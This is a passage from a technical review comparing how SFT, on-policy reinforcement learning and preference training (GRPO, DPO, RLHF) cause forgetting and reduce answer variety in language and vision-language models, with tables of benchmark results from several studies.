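| Model B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% | 2.84 | 3.52 |

Model A still answers "4" nine times as often as "0", as the original model did. Model B learned to answer "0" for every even digit, which is one of the labellings Shenfeld and colleagues used for SFT. Both are right 99% of the time, but B has moved much further from the original.

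Reinforcement learning tends to end near A because the original model writes "4" nine times as often as "0", and both earn the same reward. Discarding the wrong answers therefore leaves the nine-to-one ratio unchanged. SFT trains the model to give whichever answers are in the labels, regardless of how often the original model gave them.

The proof takes one line. Let $S$ be the set of correct answers and $\pi_0(S)$ the original model's chance of giving one. For any model $q$ that gives only correct answers,

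$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, \pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\Vert\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid S)\big) + \log \frac{1}{\pi_0(S)}.$$

The last term is the same for every $q$. The other term is zero only if $q$ keeps the original model's relative probabilities among the correct answers, so the nearest perfect model is the original with its wrong answers removed. Shenfeld and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward amounts to repeatedly discarding wrong answers and fitting the model to the rest. This converges to the nearest perfect model under conditions that real networks don't strictly meet. Ordinary gradient steps push the ratio in favour of "4" somewhat above nine to one, because "4" appears in more of the samples. But even a model that always answered "4" would have a $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$ of only 0.80.

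The formula also shows that on-policy training can't stay close to the original model if that model is rarely right. If it is right half the time, the last term is 0.69. If it is right once in a thousand attempts, the term is 6.9, so even the nearest solution is far from the original model.

### How well divergence predicts forgetting

In the digit experiment, a small network learned the parity task and clothing recognition at the same time, then trained on parity alone. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\Vert\, \pi)$ on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, regardless of the training method. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the text models, divergence explained 71%.

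The researchers also worked out which correct labels were nearest to the original network and ran SFT on those. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence, at least in the toy task, that forgetting depends more on the training answers than on the algorithm. On-policy training is a convenient way to find answers near the original model without calculating them.

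The proof concerns $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$, but the best predictor of forgetting in the measurements is the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\Vert\, \pi)$. In the digit task the difference hardly matters, since the direction used in the proof still explains 93% of the variation in forgetting.

The link between divergence and forgetting looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026). The correlation in its text-only experiments was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. Training Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle produced a divergence of 70.6 without any forgetting. SFT on knowledge questions produced a divergence of only 48.4 in the same model, but lowered its performance on other tasks by 28.9 points. Divergences therefore aren't comparable between training tasks, although within each task GRPO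 had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting.

It is also unclear why divergence on new questions should reveal damage to old abilities. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* proves that the loss on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\mathrm{old}}},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens and $\bar D_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the average divergence per token on the old task's own questions. Divergence on the new task doesn't appear in this bound. Two models could move equally far on digits and by very different amounts on clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism.

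### Which part of reinforcement learning protects the model

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning uses fresh answers from the model, makes wrong answers less likely and often includes a KL penalty. Chen, Razin and colleagues tested these differences on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task, such as following instructions (IFEval) or general knowledge (MMLU), and measured the average drop in score on the others. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. REINFORCE is an older on-policy algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group. The table gives results in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B.

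| Training | Gain on IFEval | Loss on other tasks | Gain on MMLU | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 8.6 | −0.1 |
| GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 |

Both on-policy methods forgot far less than SFT. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

Shenfeld and colleagues separately tested whether making wrong answers less likely reduces forgetting. Training only on the current model's correct answers preserved abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, a preference loss similar to DPO that used fixed right and wrong answers from other sources, did no better than SFT. Training on the current model's answers therefore seems to matter more than the penalty or the use of wrong answers.

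The answers don't have to be completely fresh, but generating them once isn't enough. When Chen, Razin and colleagues ran SFT on correct answers the original model had written before training, Qwen-2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks after learning MMLU. With the 70-billion-parameter model's answers it lost 11.9, and with GRPO only 0.5. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing, and its accuracy on the new task was comparable to SFT's or better. One likely reason is that answers written before training become less typical of the model as it changes, so repeated passes start to pull it back towards a fixed set of texts.

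### Whether careful tuning removes the difference

On-policy answers may not be needed to limit forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach reran the MMLU experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. SFT on the same kind of data then matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. In a tool-use task on Qwen2.5-7B, similar changes lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points and preserved 9.27 points on the old ones.

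They then compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and learns from the word probabilities of a copy of itself that is given a correct solution. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest combined score on the new and old tasks. On science questions, SFT gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 on the old tasks, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On bar exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. If the developer allowed a loss of at most 3 points, SFT could gain 7.3 points on the bar exam and self-distillation could gain 18.5.

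On-policy training therefore still has an advantage, but a narrower one than the earlier papers suggest. It helps most on tasks where SFT can't learn much without forgetting, and it works across a wider range of learning rates. A developer who tunes only for the new task can miss this advantage, because two settings with nearly the same gain on that task may differ greatly in how much the model forgets.

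### The jigsaw experiment

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed multimodal comparison in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them and trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the original order. Neither GPT-4o nor the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL could solve any of the puzzles, so the task was new. The training puzzles came from about 22,000 photographs, and the test used 100 more. GRPO also rewarded partly correct orders, so the model could learn before it could solve a whole puzzle.

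SFT used three kinds of answer: the order of the pieces without reasoning, reasoning written by GPT-4o, and reasoning written by the model already trained with GRPO. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. RefCOCO tests whether it can locate a described object.

| Training | Puzzles solved | RefCOCO | POPE | MMStar | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.0 | 86.2 | 62.8 | 51.3 |
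| GRPO | 75% | 89.4 | 86.0 | 64.4 | 50.0 |
| SFT, bare answers | 80% | 32.9 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 22.4 |
| SFT, GPT-4o's reasoning | 78% | 52.5 | 74.1 | 59.1 | 46.1 |
| SFT, GRPO model's reasoning | 81% | 81.4 | 83.1 | 60.4 | 48.8 |

GRPO preserved nearly everything but took 27,360 training steps, while SFT needed between 400 and 4,100. SFT on the GRPO model's answers came fairly close to GRPO on most tests and caused much less forgetting than SFT on GPT-4o's answers. The two SFT runs used the same settings, so the source of the answers probably explains most of the difference in forgetting.

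The collapse after training on bare answers was partly due to the model answering in the wrong format. When asked to locate an object, it often gave a plain list of numbers, as it would for a puzzle, instead of a labelled box. It also scored 0.0 on a multiple-choice test, far below what guessing would achieve, so it can't have been giving usable answers. The model may still have retained some of its knowledge.

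GPT-4o's explanations are an awkward comparison because GPT-4o couldn't solve the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues gave it the correct order and asked for reasoning to match, so its explanations may have been unsound as well as unfamiliar to the model being trained. A further experiment makes unsound reasoning a less likely cause of the forgetting. They stopped GRPO after one pass, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, and attached correct answers to the reasoning it had written. Most of this reasoning had presumably led to wrong answers, yet SFT on it taught the task about as well as SFT on the finished GRPO model's reasoning, with about the same amount of forgetting. The familiar wording seems to have limited forgetting even when the reasoning was poor.

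Zhang and colleagues found that the GRPO model's text was more likely under the original model than GPT-4o's text was. They connect this with forgetting by noting that if a training step on answer $a$ makes answer $b$ more likely, a step on $b$ makes $a$ more likely by about the same amount. They argue that pretraining on general knowledge must have made the GRPO model's sentences likely, so training on those sentences should do little harm to that knowledge. This is plausible but not a proof, since quite different pretraining data could have made the sentences likely.

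Text-only experiments gave the same ranking. Qwen2.5-7B scored 90.1 on GSM8K before it was trained on mathematics. Its score fell to 21.8 after training on answers without reasoning and to 85.8 after training on GPT-4o's reasoning, but was 90.3 after training on reasoning from the GRPO model.

SFT on the GRPO model's reasoning still lowered the RefCOCO score by 8.6 points, while GRPO itself lowered it by 0.6. The gap may come mostly from the learning rate, which was ten times as high for SFT, rather than from the answers.

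### Other tests on Qwen vision-language models

*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models*, from a 2026 ICML workshop, varied the learning rate and length of training while teaching Qwen2.5-VL to classify CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. GRPO caused minimal forgetting throughout, whereas SFT caused severe forgetting at high learning rates. This fits Joshi and colleagues' results, in which on-policy training was also safer under aggressive settings.

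The workshop paper also examined damage to the image encoder, which text-only studies can't detect. After training Qwen2-VL on spatial reasoning, the researchers removed the encoder and retrained it separately. The encoder from the GRPO model did about as well as the original, but the one from the SFT model still did worse.

Gentler SFT can also protect multimodal models from forgetting, though perhaps not from every kind. *Fine-tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* reports that using a low learning rate or training fewer weights prevented forgetting on unfamiliar images, but that a different kind of forgetting appeared when familiar images came with unfamiliar text.

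*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on three sets of visual questions, one after another. The forgetting score was −4.4 points with SFT, −2.8 with SFT that also replayed some earlier data, and −0.4 with GRPO. For a larger model, the scores were −7.1 with SFT and −0.2 with GRPO.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* argues that this paper's tests were too easy because the datasets were two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pretraining. It also criticises the jigsaw study for relying on a single task. Its own test uses five datasets from 2025, covering medicine, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen3-VL-4B. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and the last column excludes the final task because no further training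 followed it.

| Training | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks | Loss on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 28.1 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 13.6 points |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 8.2 points |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 17.7 points |

Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than SFT, but it caused a lot. General abilities also declined, with the average of 11 scores on other visual tests falling from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO and to 44.9 with SFT. On POPE, reinforcement learning did slightly worse than SFT. The original model scored 87.2, SFT 84.6, GRPO 83.7 and GSPO 80.8.

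The nearest-solution formula gives one reason the two studies differ. The original Qwen3-VL-4B solved only 21% of the navigation problems and 25% of the puzzles, so even the nearest good solutions were some distance from it.

The role of the KL penalty is less clear than in text-only models. The penalty reduced forgetting in the table above, but the paper found no consistent benefit across model sizes. In a separate experiment in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, when the model reasoned before answering, GRPO lowered the POPE score from 86.6 to 74.2 without the penalty and raised it to 88.5 with it. When the model answered directly, the score was higher without the penalty (87.6) than with it (84.0).

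Other studies of training on sequences of tasks also found that fresh answers help but aren't always enough. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* found that answers with the same reward can diverge from the previous model by very different amounts, and that this divergence correlates strongly with forgetting. GRPO treats such answers alike, so it doesn't reliably favor the one closest to the previous model. For robot models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that on-policy training prevented forgetting only when combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

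### When reinforcement learning erodes general abilities

In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on reasoning problems alone, without a KL penalty. The model's score on LISA, which tests whether a model can locate the region of an image that a question refers to, fell from 65.1 to 57.6. Several publicly released reasoning models also did worse than their base models on perception tests.

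Their remedy, RECAP, mixes the reasoning problems with general data, such as locating objects and reading text. It also changes the weight of each training objective over time:

1. For each objective $k$, compute its average loss over the latest window of training steps, $\mu_k$, and over the window before that, $\tilde\mu_k$.
2. Measure recent improvement as $c_k = \tilde\mu_k / \mu_k$ and instability as $i_k = \sigma_k / (\mu_k + \tilde\mu_k)$, where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the loss over both windows.
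3. Give the objective the weight $\lambda_k = K e^{(c_k + i_k)/T} / \sum_j e^{(c_j + i_j)/T}$, where $K$ is the number of objectives and $T$ is 5.

An objective that has stopped improving and become stable, such as using the right answer format, gets less weight. The table separates the effect of the general data from that of the changing weights.

| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
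|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 71.8 | 25.6 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 77.8 | 33.9 |
| With general data, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 75.3 | 31.9 |
| With general data, equal weights and KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 73.1 | 29.6 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 78.5 | 34.2 |

Reasoning-only training lowered scores on two of the study's nine benchmarks, LISA sharply and OCRBench v2 slightly, and improved the other seven. Adding general data was enough to restore the LISA score, but the equal-weight mixture lost some of the reasoning gains. RECAP recovered those gains.

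The stated reason why the weighting formula works is less certain. With $T = 5$, an objective with $c = 1$ and $i = 0.3$ gets only 6% more weight than a stable one with $c = 1$ and $i = 0$. If a skill deteriorates and its loss rises from 0.4 to 0.5, $c$ falls to 0.8, which reduces the skill's weight just when it needs more protection. Instability can offset this reduction, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

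RECAP replays existing data, whereas in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had text-only models write new answers to old questions. After each of eight tasks, the model answered questions from earlier tasks, and the researchers added the best-scoring answers to the SFT data for the next task. With Qwen2.5-7B, plain SFT lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by an average of 13.9 points. Replaying the original reference answers, in an amount equal to 1% of the new data, reduced the loss to 4.3 points, while replaying the same amount of the model's own answers reduced it to 2.3. Raising the share of its own answers to 10% reduced the loss to 0.65 points.

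Replaying the model's low-scoring answers worked worse than replaying reference answers, which mainly shows that answer quality matters too. Chen, Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the main benefit comes from using the model's own answers, but the low-scoring answers were also the model's own. Choosing the answers the model was most confident in, without checking whether they were correct, gave a loss of 2.1 points, so the filter doesn't need reference answers.

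### Where preference training fits

The evidence for preference training is thinner, because few studies vary who wrote the answers and also measure forgetting.

| Kind of preference training | Most relevant evidence | How direct it is |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO on another model's answers | SimPO forgot about as much as SFT | Tested on text only, with a related loss |
| DPO on answers the model wrote before training | LLaVA-1.5-13B regained chat ability and lost 0.6 points on MMBench | Tested, but not against DPO on another model's answers |
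| Online DPO | Results from verifiable rewards | Inferred |
| RLHF with fresh answers | Results from verifiable rewards | Inferred |

The SimPO result suggests that offline DPO on another model's answers should cause about as much forgetting as SFT. But SimPO has no reference model, and DPO often changes a model much less than SFT does, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Thede and colleagues also found that DPO caused less forgetting than instruction tuning in text-only models. Offline DPO may therefore cause little forgetting simply because it makes only small changes to the model. That protection would disappear with a higher learning rate or longer training.

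DPO on the model's own answers should be safer, but its preference pairs become outdated as the model changes. The text-only result on SFT with answers written before training shows that outdated answers can matter. The LLaVA experiment was short, so its answers may not have become outdated. Amirloo and colleagues made the closest comparison of answer sources, using LLaVA-1.6. Preferred answers from the related LLaVA-1.5 lowered the MM-Vet score slightly less than answers from GPT-4V did. This fits the on-policy explanation, but the difference is small and neither source was the model being trained.

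The nearest-solution argument is weaker for RLHF than for verifiable rewards. It depends on many answers being equally correct, but a reward model gives nearly every answer a different score. Suppose two accurate descriptions score 2.1 and 2.3, and the original model writes the higher-scoring one once in a thousand attempts. Without a KL penalty, the optimum is to write only that description, however far this is from the original model's behaviour. Training on the model's own fresh answers slows this shift, but only the penalty or stopping early limits it. The finding that GRPO barely needs its KL penalty therefore probably doesn't carry over to RLHF.

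Learning rates complicate all of these placements. Joshi and colleagues list DPO among the methods that still need testing with settings chosen to preserve old abilities as well as teach new ones. Until someone tests DPO this way on answers from different sources, a difference in forgetting between two preference methods could come from their learning rates as easily as from their data.

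## Variety of answers, new tasks and emergent abilities

Forgetting tests check abilities that developers deliberately taught and know how to measure. Multimodal models also have abilities that nobody wrote training examples for, such as LLaVA-1.5's ability to answer visual questions in Chinese. Preference training could weaken these abilities without lowering any score that developers usually check. This training is meant to make preferred answers more likely, and because probabilities add up to one, other answers must then become less likely.

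### How a small majority can crowd out other answers

Suppose a user shows a model a photograph of a lighthouse and asks it to write something about the picture. Before preference training, the model writes a plain description 80% of the time and a short story 20% of the time. When judges compare the two, they prefer the description in 60% of cases. At the optimum of the DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favour of a description grow by a factor of

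$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58.$$

The odds against a story rise from 4 to 1 to about 231 to 1, so the model writes a story only 0.4% of the time, although judges preferred the story in 40% of comparisons. RLHF has the same optimum. Training usually stops well short of it but moves the model toward it.

Training on preference sets that target hallucination could especially harm a model's storytelling. A story based on a picture of a lighthouse might name the keeper and describe last night's storm, neither of which is in the picture. A judge who checks every statement against the picture would count both as hallucinations.

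Preference data may also fail to preserve a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, since pairs with one image and one question never require it. For example, a user might show the model three photographs of receipts, each followed by the date and total in an unusual format, and then a fourth receipt with nothing after it. A model with this ability gives the fourth receipt's date and total in the same format, without any change to its weights.

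### Losing an ability or no longer showing it

A model that stops writing stories on its own may still write a good one when asked. In that case, training has changed the model's default answer but not its ability to write stories. If the model only describes the picture when asked for a story, or writes a story unrelated to the picture, training has probably damaged the ability itself.

To try to tell whether a model has lost an ability or only shows it rarely, testers can ask for the ability explicitly, add examples to the prompt or draw many answers. None of these methods can prove that the ability is gone, since a better prompt might still bring it back. An ordinary user who reads one answer is very unlikely to see an ability that appears once in a thousand attempts.

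Drawing many answers is the easiest approach to put into numbers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If a model solves a particular problem with probability $p$, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives the formula

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

In a hypothetical test with one easy and one hard question about a diagram, training makes the model much more reliable on the easy question, but also makes it almost stop using the approach that sometimes solved the hard one.

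| | Easy question | Hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 before training | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
| pass@1 after training | 90% | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| pass@100 before training | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| pass@100 after training | 100% | 9.5% | 54.8% |

Training doubles the average pass@1 but nearly halves the average pass@100. The untrained model already has the higher average at pass@4. The trained model can still solve the hard question, and would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 attempts.

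Pass@k works only where a rule can check the answer, so it can't be used for stories. Guessing also raises the score. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time.

### What Yue and colleagues found

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to ask whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. To estimate pass@k, they drew $n$ answers to each problem, counted the $c$ right ones and calculated

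$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 2 right answers out of 10, for example, the estimate of pass@3 is $1 - 56/120 = 0.53$.

For the visual test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and tested it on MathVista and MathVision without the multiple-choice questions. The trained model did better with few attempts, but the original solved more problems when both had many. The researchers also read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. Both models had reasoned correctly at least once on seven of the eight problems, so luck doesn't explain how many problems the original model solved.

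The visual results appear as curves without exact scores, and the experiment covers one model and one kind of problem. The text-only results are more detailed. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores on 821 competition mathematics problems as GRPO training continued.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

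The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Most of the narrowing therefore came after most of the gain in pass@1, which suggests that stopping early would avoid much of it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to training for too long. Narrowing wasn't universal, as three of the five other algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried gave a pass@256 slightly above the untrained model's.

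On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 problems at least once and the trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, the original model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the original had missed.

Raising the randomness of the trained model's answers to match the original's didn't close the gap, so the gap wasn't only due to the trained model choosing less randomly among the same possibilities.

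### Whether reinforcement learning can add abilities

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion to Yue and colleagues, that current training with verifiable rewards mostly preserves the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason. If the model never solves a problem during training, there is no right answer to reinforce. With groups of eight answers and a success rate of 5%, all eight will be wrong 66% of the time. Every answer then gets the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO.

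This explains why hard problems don't improve, but not why a model gets worse at them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that a model often has both a right and a wrong way of approaching a problem, and that training on a limited number of samples can commit it to the wrong one. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes two stages of training and warns that relying too heavily on already successful answers can shrink the range of problems the model can solve.

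*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides the clearest counterexample to the strong claim that reinforcement learning can only reveal what repeated sampling would have found. Qwen3-4B, a text-only model, failed every problem in one family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. Ordinary training may not achieve the same result, because the researchers designed the stages to get past the lack of early successes.

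The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a reasonable way to reconcile these results. Reinforcement learning mostly makes the original model more reliable on tasks where it already succeeds, but may produce new abilities near the limit of what the model can do.

*All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a similar loss of variety in vision-language models, whose reasoning becomes less diverse during GRPO training as one strategy comes to dominate. The researchers use Vision-R1, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as their main example, and find that more varied reasoning makes a right answer more likely. To preserve different approaches, they divide the model's answers into several groups during training.

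SFT can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), longer SFT raised a text-only model's pass@1 on mathematics from 15.2 to 15.8, but lowered its score with repeated attempts from 30.5 to 27.0. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), which used other data, SFT instead increased the variety of a text-only model's answers, and the model trained with reinforcement learning left more problems unsolved. The amount and content of the training data evidently matter as well as the method.

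How far these findings apply to preference training depends on where the answers come from. RLHF and online DPO reinforce the model's own answers, so they have the same difficulty with problems the model never solves. Offline DPO can include answers from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues found that SFT on a stronger model's reasoning widened the range of problems a model could solve. That result may not carry over to DPO, which teaches a model little about answers it would almost never write.

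### Variety and new inputs after RLHF

The best-known evidence on preference training itself is text-only. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They trained one version to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. They trained another to follow instructions and tested it on unfamiliar ones, including requests with several steps. GPT-4 judged the answers against reference answers.

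RLHF beat SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This supports the common view that RLHF generalises better, but part of its lead on unfamiliar inputs reflects its higher scores on familiar ones. Kirk and colleagues also measured how much each model's score fell on new inputs. SFT and RLHF lost similar amounts on news articles and on the easier set of new instructions, and RLHF had a clear advantage only on requests with several steps.

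To measure variety, they drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in wording and in meaning as measured by a language model. They found no meaningful difference on a third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply one another. Summaries of different posts also became more alike under RLHF, but the effect was much smaller. For instruction following, they found no meaningful differences in variety, perhaps because their measures suit short answers.

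They also tried to recover variety with a stronger KL penalty, but it lowered both the quality of the summaries, as expected, and their variety. This is a problem for the theory behind RLHF, in which one purpose of the penalty is to keep answers varied. Yue and colleagues saw something similar with verifiable rewards, where a small KL penalty barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) confirms that standard preference methods often make text-only models' answers less varied. Its method takes variety into account during training and improved both quality and variety on creative writing tasks. Preference training therefore probably doesn't have to reduce variety, at least where developers can say what kind of variety they want.

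### New rules and new pictures

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested generalisation with images. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT, then continued training it with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for both.

In the first task, the model sees four playing cards and has to combine their values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A second test keeps the rule but changes the cards from black suits to red.

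In the other task, the model has to find a route through city streets from photographs and written directions. In one test, it trains with compass directions such as "north", then has to use "left" and "right". In another, it trains on routes in New York, then has to find its way in other cities. The table shows the percentage of correct steps for the change from compass directions, and the success rate for the other tests.

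| Change from training to test | Before further training | Reinforcement learning | More SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| New card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Left and right instead of compass directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, and further SFT lowered every one. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made the model better at recognising the cards, while SFT made it worse. The largest gain, for new cities, needs some caution because the test may have been very small. All three percentages correspond to whole numbers of routes out of 18.

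Other parts of the experiment limit what it shows about preference training. The rewards came from rules that checked each answer, not from human preferences. The model could also try again after the checker rejected an answer. In the text version of the card game, allowing ten checks per problem during training improved performance under the new rule by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points for one check. Much of the benefit may come from practice at correcting mistakes, which a fixed set of preference pairs doesn't provide.

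The comparison may also have been unfair to SFT. On the card game with images, SFT couldn't match reinforcement learning even under the original rule, despite ten further runs with different settings. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that SFT appears to memorise largely because every training example uses the same prompt. Varying the prompts removed much of this apparent memorisation, and adding worked reasoning helped SFT generalise to harder problems. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks.

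Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to an imbalance in the amount of data. In their text-only experiments, reinforcement learning used eight answers to each mathematics problem, while standard SFT used one. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on 12 reasoning tasks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and standard SFT scored lower. When SFT used as many answers as reinforcement learning, about 138,000, it did about as well. SFT on a mixture of 90% answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model did better still.

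To see what the extra answers contained, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the method used in each solution. This produced 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and the trained models used these more often on other kinds of problem. If rare methods help models with new tasks, training that concentrates probability on the most common successful answers could do hidden damage. However, this is partly an inference from correlations, and in the same experiments reinforcement learning improved performance on new tasks even though it tends to reduce variety.

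Some of the differences may also come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, one of the 12 tasks, the original model scored 9.2, the model trained with reinforcement learning 45.7, and the model trained on the larger model's answers 1.1. The last model probably failed to give its answers in the expected format, as a model did after SFT in the jigsaw experiment.

### Preference training on medical images

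In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) broadly tested preference methods on images other than everyday photographs. They trained two medical models with nine versions of DPO, using 10,000 instructions from each model's earlier training data. The table shows some of the results for LLaVA-Med. Completeness is the percentage of statements in a reference text that also appear in the model's answer.

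| Training | Accuracy on questions | Completeness of captions | Completeness of X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 9.11 | 15.83 |
| SFT | 41.0 | 9.66 | 10.96 |
| DPO, errors written by GPT-4o | 41.3 | 12.22 | 11.02 |
| DPO, the model's own best and worst answers | 39.0 | 9.12 | 18.33 |
| mDPO | 41.9 | 10.44 | 12.75 |
| MMedPO, a medical method | 40.1 | 11.38 | 10.82 |

Every version of DPO improved accuracy on questions, but SFT did about as well. Seven of the nine DPO versions also made X-ray reports less complete. This gain on one task and loss on another looks like narrowing, but SFT caused almost the same loss, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to learning from preferences.

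The other model, HuatuoGPT-Vision, showed no such loss. The completeness of its reports barely changed with SFT and rose slightly with eight of the nine DPO versions. Kim, Lee and colleagues note that many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

Completeness also measures only part of what changed. Two experts examined 40 of LLaVA-Med's X-ray reports and found severe misreadings of the image in 82.5% of them before training, 77.5% after SFT and 57.5% after DPO with GPT-4o's errors. The DPO model's reports covered less but were also less often badly wrong, so "weaker generalisation" doesn't describe the change well.

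### Better reasoning in InternVL

The strongest multimodal evidence against general narrowing comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*. They trained InternVL2-8B on about 3 million preference pairs covering mathematics, science, charts, documents and general questions. InternVL2 models wrote both answers in each pair. If a question had a known solution, the researchers preferred an answer that reached it to one that didn't. Otherwise, the model wrote the preferred answer with the image, then rewrote the second half without the image to produce the rejected answer.

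Their method, mixed preference optimisation (MPO), combines DPO with two other losses, one of which is SFT on the preferred answers. The table compares MPO with SFT alone on the same answers. On the visual tests, the model reasoned step by step before answering.

| Training | MathVista | MM-Vet | POPE | Average of 13 text-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 54.7 | 82.9 | 62.1 |
| SFT | 64.2 | 53.8 | 84.0 | 62.0 |
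| MPO | 67.0 | 56.2 | 88.1 | 63.0 |

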